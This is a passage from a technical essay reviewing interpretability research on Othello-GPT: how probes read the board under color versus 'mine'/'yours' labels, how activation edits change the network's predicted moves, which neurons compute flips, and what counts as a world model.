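Li and colleagues found that larger probes were more accurate, which the ideal formula does not predict. In real activations, m and p are noisy and mixed with other features, and gradient descent may not find the two-unit solution even where it exists. Extra hidden units could help with both problems.

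You can recover the colors without a hidden layer by running one linear probe for the owner and another for the turn, then multiplying the results. Baldwin found that his turn probe's directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were almost exactly opposite, so the turn behaves like the single signed number p in the formula.

### What a probe scores if it cannot see color

If the derivation is right, a linear probe for color should do little better than the coin-tossing probe described earlier, which identifies every empty square and guesses the color of the others. That probe's error rate follows from the rules of the game alone.

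The board has 4 discs at the start and gains one with each move, so 4 + t squares are occupied after t moves. The probe gets half of them wrong, so its error rate is

(4 + t) / (2 × 64)

The network reads at most 59 moves. The average of t from 1 to 59 is 30, which gives an error rate of 34/128, or 26.6%. The four center squares are always occupied, so their error rate is 50%. The other 60 squares are occupied half the time on average, so their average error rate is 25%.

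This average applies to the 2022 study only if the study covered the whole board and the whole game. Li and colleagues probed all 64 squares, and always guessing "empty" gave them an error rate of 52.95%, close to the 34/64, or 53.1%, that the disc count predicts for full games. (A footnote in their paper gives 47% for the same guess, but that must be its accuracy rather than its error rate.) Garg reports a chance accuracy of 46% in his sample, which is what the formula gives if it includes the position after move 60. Nanda drops the first and last five positions, which leaves the average at 34 discs because it removes the same number from each end.

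The linear color probes on trained networks did better than 26.6%, by about six percentage points in the 2022 study and by one to two and a half points in later work by Nanda et al., Hazineh et al., and Garg.

We should expect some improvement, because the proof that logistic regression ends up at zero assumes that the averages of p, m and c are exactly zero, and in real games they are only close to it.

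The average of p is close to zero, since the players alternate. The average of m is not, because the player who has just moved tends to have more discs. Let L be that player's lead after some move. The opponent moves next, starting L discs behind, adds one disc and turns over f more. Each flip changes the difference by two, so the opponent's new lead is

L′ = −L + 1 + 2f

Every move must flip at least one disc, so L + L′ is at least 3. As long as nobody passes, the player who has just moved is therefore ahead by at least 1.5 discs on average. For example, Black's first move turns a 2–2 board into 4–1.

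Discs labeled "yours" are more common than discs labeled "mine". Using the turn direction alone, a linear probe can therefore guess black when White is to move and white when Black is to move. With 34 discs on the board and a lead of 1.5, this guess is right about 52% of the time. The best linear color score in Nanda and colleagues' paper corresponds to getting about 53% of discs right, if the probe made no mistakes about empty squares, so this guess could account for nearly all of that score.

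Some squares are also more often one color than the other, at least early in the game, so the average of c for those squares isn't zero. For example, all four of Black's possible first moves leave black discs on D5 and E4, so a probe that labels those squares black after the first move will always be right.

The activation also contains the owners of the other 63 squares. A neighboring disc's owner, m′, can help a linear probe find c only if the average of c·m′ is not zero. Since c = p·m, this product equals p·(m·m′), where m·m′ indicates whether the two discs have the same owner. Neighbors may well tend to match, but if they match about as often on Black's turns as on White's, multiplying by p cancels that tendency in the average.

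The 2022 score is harder to explain, because the last mover's lead alone would account for 61% of discs only if players flipped an average of about seven discs per move. Later probes of the same network scored lower, so the excess probably comes from how the 2022 study trained or tested its probes rather than from the network.

In a test relevant to the derivation, Garg gave linear probes the same information as his baseline without flips, then measured how much adding the network's activations improved accuracy. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.9% for relative labels but did not improve for color labels, where it went from 76.8% to 76.7%.

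### When a player passes

In the formula, p stands for the player who really moves next, so a pass breaks its link with the move count. Let q = +1 after an even number of moves and −1 after an odd number. Without passes, p = q. Each pass reverses the sign, so after k passes,

p = (−1)^k · q

Relabeling discs by odd and even moves means computing c·q, the disc's color times the parity of the move number. This equals the mine/theirs label m after an even number of passes and −m after an odd number, so it is also an exclusive-or, of m and the parity of the passes. Passes are uncommon and mostly come late, so c·q equals m in most positions. A linear probe can learn that pattern and will be wrong in the other positions.

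Even one pass can make many labels wrong. If the only pass in a game comes after move 54, the labels are wrong for all 363 discs in the six positions after moves 54 to 59. That is 9.6% of the game's 3,776 labels.

Nanda removed games with passes from his data, so odd and even moves matched the two players exactly. Nanda and colleagues also define their labels by odd and even moves. Their best probe was wrong on only 0.4% of squares, so if the network follows the actual turn, at most about one in 24 of their test games could have included a pass like the one above. Their probes also became less accurate near the end of the game, and they suggested that the full board either stops being useful to the network or becomes hard for it to compute. Wrong labels could be part of the reason if some of their test games included passes.

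Passes make it much harder for the network to compute whose turn it is. Its input doesn't mark them, so to get p right it must in effect compute whether a player had no legal move at some earlier point, which depends on the board at that time. Baldwin's turn probe is over 99% accurate, but this is weaker evidence that the network does this than it might seem. Passes are rare, so a probe that read only whether the number of moves was odd or even would score almost as well. Baldwin also lists a token for passing in his network's vocabulary, and if his games used it, counting tokens would always give the right player.

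In Garg's more telling test of the original network, the top prediction after a pass was still legal 98.67% of the time. A network that only counted moves would predict a move for the wrong player. Immediately after a pass, that player has no legal move, which is why they passed.

### Labels that depend on context

The same problem can arise outside Othello. Suppose a network stores a variable Y as a direction, and a researcher probes for a label that depends on both Y and a context variable Z. A linear probe may fail to recover the label even if the network also stores Z as a direction.

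A ship's log might record whether the ship is sailing with or against the tide, and whether the tide is running north or south. Together these entries determine the ship's heading, but no weighted sum of them does, because "with the tide" means north when the tide runs north and south when it runs south.

A linear probe can read some labels that depend on context. For example, "this disc is mine and Black is to move" combines the same two variables, but one line can separate its corner of the square from the other three. The probe fails when a change of context reverses the relationship between Y and the label.

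There is a simple way to state when a linear probe could still succeed. Let μ(Y, Z) be the average activation in each of the four cases. If Y and Z each contribute their own direction, and everything else averages out, then

μ(+,+) + μ(−,−) = μ(+,−) + μ(−,+)

The two cases on one diagonal then have the same midpoint as the two on the other, so no flat boundary can separate the diagonals. To make the product linearly readable, the network has to make the midpoints differ by adding a term that depends on Y and Z jointly. It might add one because later computations use the product, or as a side effect of other computations, and some language models contain exclusive-ors that linear probes can read. The poor color scores suggest that Othello-GPT adds very little of such a joint term for disc color.

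The algebra is symmetric between colors and relative labels. Since p·p = 1, the equation c = m·p can also be written as m = c·p. If the network had stored each disc's color along with the player to move, linear probes would have read the colors and failed on "mine" and "yours" for the same reason.

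## Does the network use the board that the probes read?

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the board state, but the network might never use it. Nanda warns that a probe can pick up leftovers or side effects of some computation and mislead us about how the network reaches its answer. This could happen with Othello-GPT because the legal moves alone reveal a good deal of the board.

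Hazineh and colleagues found a board that a probe could read but the network did not use. They trained single-layer networks, the smallest of which predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes read the relative labels from these networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones. But when they changed the board in a single-layer network's activations, the predicted moves did not change to match.

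An intervention can test whether the network uses its record of the board. If it does, changing one disc in that record should change the predicted moves just as changing that disc on a real board would change the legal moves.

### What one edited disc should do

After Black plays C4 and White plays C3, it is Black's turn. Black has discs on C4, E4 and D5, and White has discs on C3, D4 and E5. A researcher could edit the activations so that D4 becomes "mine" instead of "yours", without changing the list of moves.

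| Move | Original board | Edited board | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | legal | illegal | D4 was the only disc it outflanked |
| B2 | illegal | legal | C3 now lies between B2 and a black disc on D4 |
| F6 | illegal | legal | E5 now lies between F6 and a black disc on D4 |
| C2, E6, F5 | legal | legal | D4 is not in their lines |

If the network uses its board, it should stop predicting D3 as a legal move and start predicting B2 and F6. It can't have memorized this answer, because no legal game reaches the edited board. White's first move always leaves at least three white discs, and the edited board has only two.

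To turn this idea into a score, Li and colleagues count the legal moves on the edited board (five in the example) and take that many of the network's top predictions. The score is the number of errors, meaning illegal moves in this list plus legal moves missing from it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors. If the edit had no effect, the network's list would be C2, D3, E6, F5 and some fifth move. The score would be four, or two if the fifth move were B2 or F6.

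### Editing through the nonlinear probe

Training a probe means adjusting its weights to suit the activations. For their edits, Li and colleagues did the reverse. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation vector x by gradient descent:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here α is the step size and L is the cross-entropy between the probe's predicted board and the target board. A few such steps change the probe's prediction from "D4 is white" to "D4 is black".

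The researchers edited only the vector at the latest move, which the network uses to predict the next one. The vectors at earlier moves still described the real game, and attention heads in later layers kept bringing in information from them. In one case, the researchers flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the network had flipped it back by the sixth. They therefore chose a starting layer and repeated the edit at every layer after it. The network stopped undoing the C4 change after further edits.

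Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. The edits worked best when they started at the fourth layer and so covered five layers. The average error fell from 2.68 without an edit to 0.12 on reachable boards, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. Since errors come in pairs, 0.12 means about six wrong moves per 100 edits, so at least 94 of every 100 move lists were fully correct. The unreachable boards are the harder test because memorized positions could not have helped.

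Li and colleagues found that editing the board changed the network's predicted moves to match only if enough layers remained to compute the legal moves from the edited board. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe's output matched the new board, but the network's predicted moves did not. This is evidence against the possibility that gradient descent had simply written the new moves into the vector without going through a board. In that case, edits to the last layers should have worked best, because only a linear step separates the final vector from the predictions.

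They also used edits to test which discs a prediction depends on. For each square, they changed its contents in the activations and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move would turn over several discs in a row, only the nearest one mattered. This fits the rules, because if a disc further along already belonged to the player, the move would still outflank the nearer ones. If a move outflanked discs along two lines, breaking one line did not rule the move out. The championship network's predictions depended on many other squares too, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

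These successful edits were the reason Nanda had seen moderate evidence for a nonlinear board. But the gradient at any one activation is itself just a direction. Suppose the probe computes color as the product c = m·p, where m is the disc's owner and p is the player to move. Then

∂c/∂m = p

To make a disc black, the gradient raises m on Black's turns and lowers it on White's. Gradient descent would thus have converted colors into relative labels without anyone asking it to, and the edits could succeed even if the network stored the owner as a direction. (The gradient could also have changed p, which would satisfy the probe without changing the disc's owner. The new moves suggest that it did change the owner.)

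### Editing along one direction

Nanda's first linear edit changed a single coordinate. Let v be a direction of length one that separates "mine" from "yours" for some square. The edit reverses the activation's coordinate along v, which is v·x, and multiplies it by a scale s:

x′ = x − (1 + s)(v·x)v

The edit leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Nanda's first attempt, with s = 1, worked with a single edit after the fifth of the eight layers. Other cases were less straightforward. The results depended on the scale (Nanda tried values from 0 to 16), and one edit worked well only when made a layer earlier. The newly legal moves tended to get less probability than moves that had been legal all along. Nanda looked only at individual cases and considered this the weakest part of the investigation.

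Nanda and colleagues then ran the systematic test, with a simpler formula:

x′ = x + α·w

Here w is the probe's direction for the label they want the square to have, and α scales it. To change D4 from "yours" to "mine", they add the "mine" direction for D4. To erase the disc, they add the "empty" direction. They do this at every layer. The paper does not give the value of α.

The table shows average errors on 1,000 test cases, scored as in the 2022 study.

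| Edit | No edit | Gradient descent, nonlinear probe | Adding a direction, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For flips, the two methods differ by only one wrong move per 100 edits. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so the network's training games never include a square that becomes empty after being played on. Even so, the network made only about one wrong move per 100 erasures. The linear edit also worked late in the game, reducing the average error from 1.988 to 0.112 in positions after move 30.

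Gradient descent can tailor a different change to each position. Nanda distrusted it because such a flexible method can easily take a network far from its normal operation. The linear edit adds the same vector for a given square, label and layer, regardless of the other discs. The probe learned that vector only to read the board, but adding it also changes the network's moves correctly. A probe score alone can't provide this evidence of a consistent direction.

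Baldwin ran a similar test on the turn variable in his own network. He switched the player to move by adding the "black to play" direction after the first layer. The board that his probes read did not change immediately, but the network rebuilt it for the new player over the next few layers, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. The rebuilt board contained mistakes, and in Baldwin's example two illegal moves got as much probability as the legal ones. The edit was also unreliable in the first several moves of a game. Still, the result suggests that the network uses both facts that determine a disc's color.

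Lee and colleagues, who built the probe with parts shared across the board, later repeated the linear edits. They got close to zero errors on 1,000 samples, even when they added several vectors to change several squares at once. They counted any move with a probability above 1% as a prediction, so the test did not fix the number of predictions in advance. But they tried a range of scales on every sample, and the near-zero errors may depend on choosing a good scale for each one.

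### Where the edits work

Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. They took two possible next moves in the same game, ran the network on one of them, and changed its activations to encode the board after the other move. They then checked whether its predictions resembled those it makes after the other move. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes read the board almost perfectly there.

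This agrees with what Li and colleagues found when they edited only the deepest layers, and it makes the one-layer network less puzzling. Only the final linear step follows that network's single layer, so no later layer could use the board. A four-layer network with one attention head per layer behaved much like the full-sized one.

It is less clear how many layers a researcher must edit. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed, and suggested that the network either keeps using information from earlier layers or undoes the edit. Baldwin edited a single layer of his network to flip two discs, and the predictions were nearly perfect. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) distinguishes between reading a world model and controlling the network that uses it. A single layer may be enough for reading, but controlling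 a network that builds and uses its model over several layers may require edits at several of them.

### Side effects and oversized edits

An edit to one square can leak into others. Adding α·w for the square A1 changes the probe's score for B2 by

α · (w_B2 · w_A1)

which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Baldwin found that the directions for neighboring squares tend to overlap. When he flipped A1 from white to black in one position, which should not have affected the legal moves, B2 turned black as well and the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The prediction was wrong for the board Baldwin wanted but right for the board that his probes then read from the network, so even this failure suggests that the network uses what the probes read. It is less clear whether the network itself mixes the two squares or the probe had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

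Li and colleagues had tried to prevent such leaks by penalizing changes to the other squares, but this did not clearly help. The average error in that experiment was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, depending on the penalty's weight.

Large edits raise a different problem, because they can produce activations that never occur in a real game. The network's response to them may not reflect how it normally works. Baldwin trained a network on players with a preferred corner, and pushing it too strongly toward another corner made all moves about equally likely, legal or not. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, repeated the board edits on new networks at all eight layers, with a scale of 5, and warn that this "may over-intervene". The right edit size can also change during a game. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation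 Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess network had to shrink exponentially as the input grew longer to keep the outputs valid.

A successful edit is still useful evidence even if the resulting activation is unnatural, because random damage would rarely produce exactly the moves that are legal on the edited board. Baldwin tested an extreme case by replacing the whole activation vector at one position after a given layer. He took a board from a different game and used the probe's weights in reverse to construct a new vector that would encode it. He expected the network to output nonsense. In about 28,000 such tests, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5, and in the example he shows, the network still clearly separated the legal moves from the illegal ones. When he replaced the vector after earlier layers, the network mostly went back to the real board. When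 he replaced it after later layers, the new vector lacked other things that the network needed to finish its calculation.

### Other encodings

An edit can succeed with a direction that only roughly matches the one the network uses, so even a perfect edit doesn't show that its direction is the only one that matters. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move removes the outflanked discs instead of turning them over. Separate probes for the two games had directions with an average cosine similarity of about 0.67, yet the directions from ordinary Othello edited boards in the variant almost as well as the variant's own. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.67, adding the first moves the activation about two-thirds as far along the second's direction as adding the second would, and scaling up the first makes up the difference.

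Lee and colleagues found that edits with their shared probe worked as well as those with ordinary linear probes, but they do not claim that the network itself divides the board into the same parts.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's predicted moves using a different direction. They trained a probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, then subtracted its "flipped" direction for one of those discs. The average error fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This works less well than adding "mine" or "yours", but it shows that more than one kind of label gives some control over the same disc.

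The network may also hold backup copies of the board. It was trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero, and Nanda thinks this encouraged redundancy. Adding a vector doesn't remove a second copy, though a large enough vector might outweigh it. In the test described earlier, researchers removed each square's probe directions and retrained the probe. They found no second linear copy, but a linear probe could have missed a nonlinear one.

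## How does the network compute the board, and how complete is its model of the game?

Othello-GPT has to work out the effects of many moves at once, because it has too few layers to update the board after every move, as a person replaying a game would. In a transformer, a layer can use only what lower layers have computed at earlier positions, so passing a finished board from each move to the next would take another layer for every move. Nanda and colleagues note that a full game would need 60 layers, and the network has eight.

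### Which squares are occupied

To track which squares are occupied, the network only needs to copy past moves into the vector at the latest position, and attention heads in the first layer do this. For an earlier move m, a head takes the move's table entry E[m], multiplies it by two weight matrices, V and O, and adds a share of the result to the latest vector:

played(m) = E[m] · V · O

Nanda and colleagues calculated this product for all 60 squares and compared it with their probe's direction for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 when they used the best-matching head for each square. A similarity of −1 would mean the directions were exactly opposite, and random directions in a space of this size are usually within a few hundredths of zero. Copying a move therefore amounts to marking its square as not empty.

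The probes' accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before the first layer to 98.9% after that layer's attention heads, before its MLP had run.

### Whose discs they are

Some heads copy only one player's moves. Nanda and colleagues found two heads in the first layer that attend to the moves of the player about to move and three that attend to the opponent's. They also compared 4,569 partial games that included the move A4 with legal games in which another move replaced it. Different heads carried the information that A4 was occupied, depending on who had played there.

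The network can tell the players apart by counting. Suppose move t was the latest and nobody has passed. The opponent made moves t, t − 2, t − 4 and so on, and the player about to move made the others. A disc belongs to whoever last placed it or turned it over. If that happened at move j, the disc is

- "yours" if t − j is even
- "mine" if t − j is odd

In the opening C4, C3, the second move was the last to change D4, so t − j is 0 and the disc there is "yours". The disc on C4 has not changed since the first move, so t − j is 1 and the disc is "mine".

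The advantage of relative labels comes after counting, when the network updates flipped discs. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and a disc that has just been flipped is always "yours", so a neuron that detects a flip can make the same update after Black's moves and White's. If the network stored colors, it would need a second neuron or an extra input for whose turn it is. Relative labels don't make the counting itself easier, because color is just as easy to get from j (black if j is odd, white if it is even).

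The difficult part is finding j, since whether a move flips a disc depends on the board before that move. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move flipped. Most squares don't change on a given move, so they used the F1 score, which combines the share of real flips the probe finds with the share of its reported flips that are real. The score rose from 75% at the first depth they tested to 95% at the fourth and 97% at the sixth.

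In Othello-GPT, the readings of the flips and of the board improve together, with board accuracy rising from 90.9% to 99.4% over the same layers. A step-by-step program would instead find the flips first and then use them to update the board. Nanda and colleagues call the record of flips unexpected and treat it as a hint about the rest of the computation, which they did not fully trace.

### One neuron and its rule

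In 2024, another group of researchers traced one piece of that computation to a single neuron in the second layer. The neuron follows a rule about one row of the board:

If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

The rule doesn't need to check D4, a center square that always holds a disc. A neuron in the first layer checks B4 by activating when that square does not appear earlier in the list of moves, and it then suppresses the second neuron. Attention heads supply the information about earlier moves.

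The rule is often right. If the player who took A4 outflanked the discs on B4 and C4, that player now holds B4, C4 and D4, because the disc on D4 was either at the far end of the line or also flipped.

But the rule doesn't take into account who owned the discs. Suppose B4 already belonged to the player who took A4. That player then turned over nothing along row 4 and must have outflanked a disc in another direction. If C4 belonged to the other player before the move, it still does afterward, yet the neuron pushes it toward "yours". The researchers found that the network usually corrected such errors, but only in later layers. The probe readings for individual squares often fluctuated before settling, mostly around the sixth layer.

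Cao and colleagues describe this as a circuit for the flanking rule, but it handles only one line from one square. Other neurons detect the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that one direction separates "mine" from "yours" on all 64 squares. The network seems to store its results in a common format but compute them with rules specific to each square.

The researchers found a similar arrangement for choosing moves. A move is legal if an empty square, one or more "yours" discs and a "mine" disc lie in a row. An 8×8 board has 1,036 such patterns, counting 76 whose empty square is a center square, where nobody can play. The researchers found 610 neurons that respond to a group of patterns that all make the same move legal, with F1 scores above 0.99 across 60,000 boards. Those in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of the patterns.

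Switching off pattern neurons in the fourth through seventh layers lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and barely affected other moves. Switching them off in the last layer raised the matching move's probability by 15%. Neurons in that layer seem to lower the probability of legal moves, perhaps because the network has to spread its probability evenly over all of them.

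*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* later automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, with the contents of the squares as inputs. According to Cao and colleagues, this method also located the neurons for outflanking mainly in layers 5 and 6, counting from zero.

The 2024 group's best guess was that the network relies on many independent rules of thumb, although they could not rule out a compact algorithm working alongside those rules. A computation made of many local rules can still be exact. A short Othello program loops over every square and checks eight directions, and a machine that ran all those checks at once would also look like hundreds of unrelated detectors. The A4 neuron is cruder than those checks because its rule is sometimes wrong, and the network depends on other rules to correct it.

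### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer where their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final linear step to the vector at each layer to find the first layer where the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

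In the first half of the game, the network usually computed the board before the legal moves. From about move 30, it sometimes computed the moves first, and this became more common toward the end. The network may not need the whole board to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues tried two looser tests. One required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and the other required only the squares that made each move legal to be correct. The network still sometimes computed the moves first in these tests.

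Late in the game there are few empty squares, and each is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may then use simpler clues, such as whether an empty square has "mine" discs around it or lies on the edge. Their edits to the network's board state still changed the predicted moves after move 30, so the network was still using the board. It may combine the two methods, making an initial prediction in the early layers and refining it with the board state later. A shortcut like this may also be one reason the probes lose accuracy near the end of the game.

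### Two routes to the same board

Predicting legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has a coherent model of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four on a board 1,000 rows high. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one-seventh would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

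Two stricter tests compare the continuations the network allows after different lists of moves. If two lists lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, the network should allow continuations that are legal on one board but not the other only after the list that leads to the board where they are legal. These continuations can be many moves long, because different boards may have the same legal next moves.

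For the first test on Othello, they found pairs of random games that reached the same board. They sampled 30 continuations from the network after one game and checked whether it gave each move a probability above 1% after the other game. The pair failed if any move did not meet that threshold. For the second test, they measured precision (the share of differences in the network's output that were real) and recall (the share of real differences that appeared in its output). They used the two networks that Li and colleagues had released.

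| Network | Same board, same continuations | Different boards, precision | Different boards, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games, the usual Othello-GPT, passed almost perfectly, which people sometimes miss when they cite the study as evidence against Othello-GPT. The paper's general message is that generative models have incoherent world models, but in Othello only the network trained on championship games showed this.

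The championship network's zero makes it look worse than it is, because its top prediction was illegal about 5% of the time in the 2022 study, and at that rate 30 long continuations would almost always include a mismatch. But a second experiment confirms that the network is fragile. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games but sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one. When they replaced 10% of the moves, only 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal throughout, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games. Results were similar when the replacement was the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

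Training on random games probably helps because those games reach many kinds of positions. Experts avoid most legal moves, so a network trained on their games gets few examples of positions that follow bad moves.

Cao and colleagues got a lower figure for the same random-game network. They had it play 1,000 games by sampling moves from its predicted probabilities, and 885 games contained only legal moves, or about one illegal move in 500. The network's top prediction is illegal far less often, but sampling sometimes picks an illegal move that the network gave a small probability.

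Researchers tested whether the network's activations show that a move broke the rules, even though its training games contained no illegal moves. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and trained a linear probe on the vector at that move. The probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe also identified which rule the move broke, with 78% accuracy across four equally common classes. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute. Perhaps repeating a move changes the activations little because the network already represents that square as occupied.

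### What a network learns next

A network might track the board well enough to predict moves but not rely on it when learning a different task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training new networks on Othello games, rather than using the 2022 networks, and then fine-tuning them (continuing their training on a different task).

For the new task, the researchers randomly assigned each board a label of 0 or 1. They fine-tuned each network to predict these labels on 100 such datasets of 100 examples each, then looked at its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that reach the same board, and its answers for different boards should not consistently match. They scored each property from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

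The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning. Learning to predict moves had not helped the model treat the same board alike, and had made it worse at telling different boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues then tested which boards the trained networks grouped together. The transformer's score for telling boards apart was 0.63 when their legal moves differed, but only 0.46 when different boards had the same legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had some squares wrong but exactly the right set of legal moves, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to predict the next move.

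I would not read the low scores as proof that the board is missing, because the labels were random.

A network that stores the board square by square tends to produce similar outputs for similar boards, but a perfect score requires unrelated outputs for boards that differ by a single disc. Boards with the same legal moves are probably alike in other ways too, which could explain part of the gap between 0.46 and 0.63.

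In the same study, Vafa and colleagues found evidence that training on Othello helps with other questions about the board. They fine-tuned the networks to predict whether the board held more black or white discs. The transformer trained on Othello was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. It also did better at predicting which half of the board held more black discs (96.5% against 85.5%). Unlike random labels, the answers to these questions depend in a simple way on the contents of the squares.

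In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation for why a network might record some squares less well than others. At any point in a game, some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Recording them has no immediate benefit, but the network can still learn to do so in two indirect ways. First, the network can use the record at later positions, which the researchers call pre-caching. Second, the network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learned where a square mattered will also run where the square doesn't matter, which they call circuit sharing.

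They trained their own Othello network and found that linear probes were more accurate on squares that affected the next move than on squares that didn't. They then repeated the training run and estimated how much each kind of training signal contributed to the network's record of each square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these contributions, where a positive number means the signal helped build the record.

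| Training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct signal made no clear contribution, and most of the network's record of them came from circuit sharing. This is consistent with the cases where the network represents the board incorrectly but still predicts the right legal moves, since errors should be most common on the squares that matter least at that moment.

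### Seven language models

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2, on the games that Li and colleagues had collected. After training on all the random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. On championship games, the two-move error rate was at least 21.9%, even with all the training data.

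Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations. They took the last-layer vectors from two models, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and measured how similar the vectors became. Across the pairs they tested, the average cosine similarity ranged from 69% to 97%. They fitted some of the maps without specifying which vectors came from the same position. In the examples they show, a square's closest match in a model's vectors was often its neighbor on the board.

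They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but it is less direct. The comparison shows that two models resemble each other, which could be because both track the move number or which moves tend to follow which. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games. With that little data, the models trained on random games still made illegal predictions 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity can hardly come from tracking the board accurately.

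### What counts as a world model?

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. For Li and colleagues, the "world" is the current board, so a network has a world model if it represents the board and uses that representation. Yuan and Søgaard ask for a mapping of the world that is ideally a homomorphism, meaning it preserves structure. In Othello, this would mean that updating the network's representation for a new move gives the same result as making the move on a real board and encoding the result.

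*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise treats the game as a process that updates the board, plus a rule for which moves are legal. It argues that a system trained only on moves can learn an internal model of both.

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 definition concerns only behavior. A network recovers the game if, after any legal list of moves, it allows exactly the continuations that the rules allow. They prove that this is equivalent to allowing exactly the legal next moves after every such list. A perfect predictor would therefore have a perfect world model by this definition, regardless of how it worked inside, but the Connect Four example shows that an almost perfect predictor can be far from having one. Their 2025 study uses a different criterion, that the network should build on the board when it learns a new task.

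Linear probes are evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board, and Garg's baseline shows that this representation includes the effects of flips. Together with the edits, the probes are also evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves. They don't show how the network computes the flips. Their readings could be nearly perfect even if a neuron a few layers earlier used a rule of thumb for row 4.

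A network can behave incoherently even when a linear probe reads its state accurately. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. For a network trained on random routes, a linear probe identified the current intersection 99% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations after both only half the time.

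Both results can be true because a probe ignores most of the activation. Suppose the vector is

x = (record of the current state) + (traces of the route)

A network may represent both the current board and information about the moves that led to it. A linear probe can read the board and ignore the other information, even if the network's predictions depend on both. Two move sequences that reach the same board would then give the same probe reading but different predictions. The Othello network trained on random games allowed the same next moves after different sequences for 98% of the boards tested, so the order of the moves seems to have little effect on which moves it allows next.

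## Have other failed linear probes succeeded after a change of labels?

The closest parallel to Othello-GPT comes from language models, where a probe trained to recognize true sentences can get nearly every answer backward once the sentences contain "not". Chess is a weaker parallel because the best-known study of a chess network used the relative labels without testing whether they were necessary.

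### Chess

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. One had 8 layers and the other 16, and both used vectors of 512 numbers, as Othello-GPT does. They read the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time and learned to predict the next one.

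Karvonen then trained linear probes to sort each square into 13 classes, one for an empty square and 12 for the six kinds of piece on each side. The best probes were 99.1% accurate on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on networks with random weights.

Karvonen used the labels "mine" and "yours", following Nanda and colleagues, but trained one set of 64 probes on positions with White to move and another on positions with Black to move. Within each set, "mine" always means the same color, so switching back to color labels would only rename the classes. Nanda's odd-move and even-move probes had the same design, and they read colors from Othello-GPT accurately. The 99.6% result is therefore equally consistent with a network that stores colors and one that stores "mine" and "yours".

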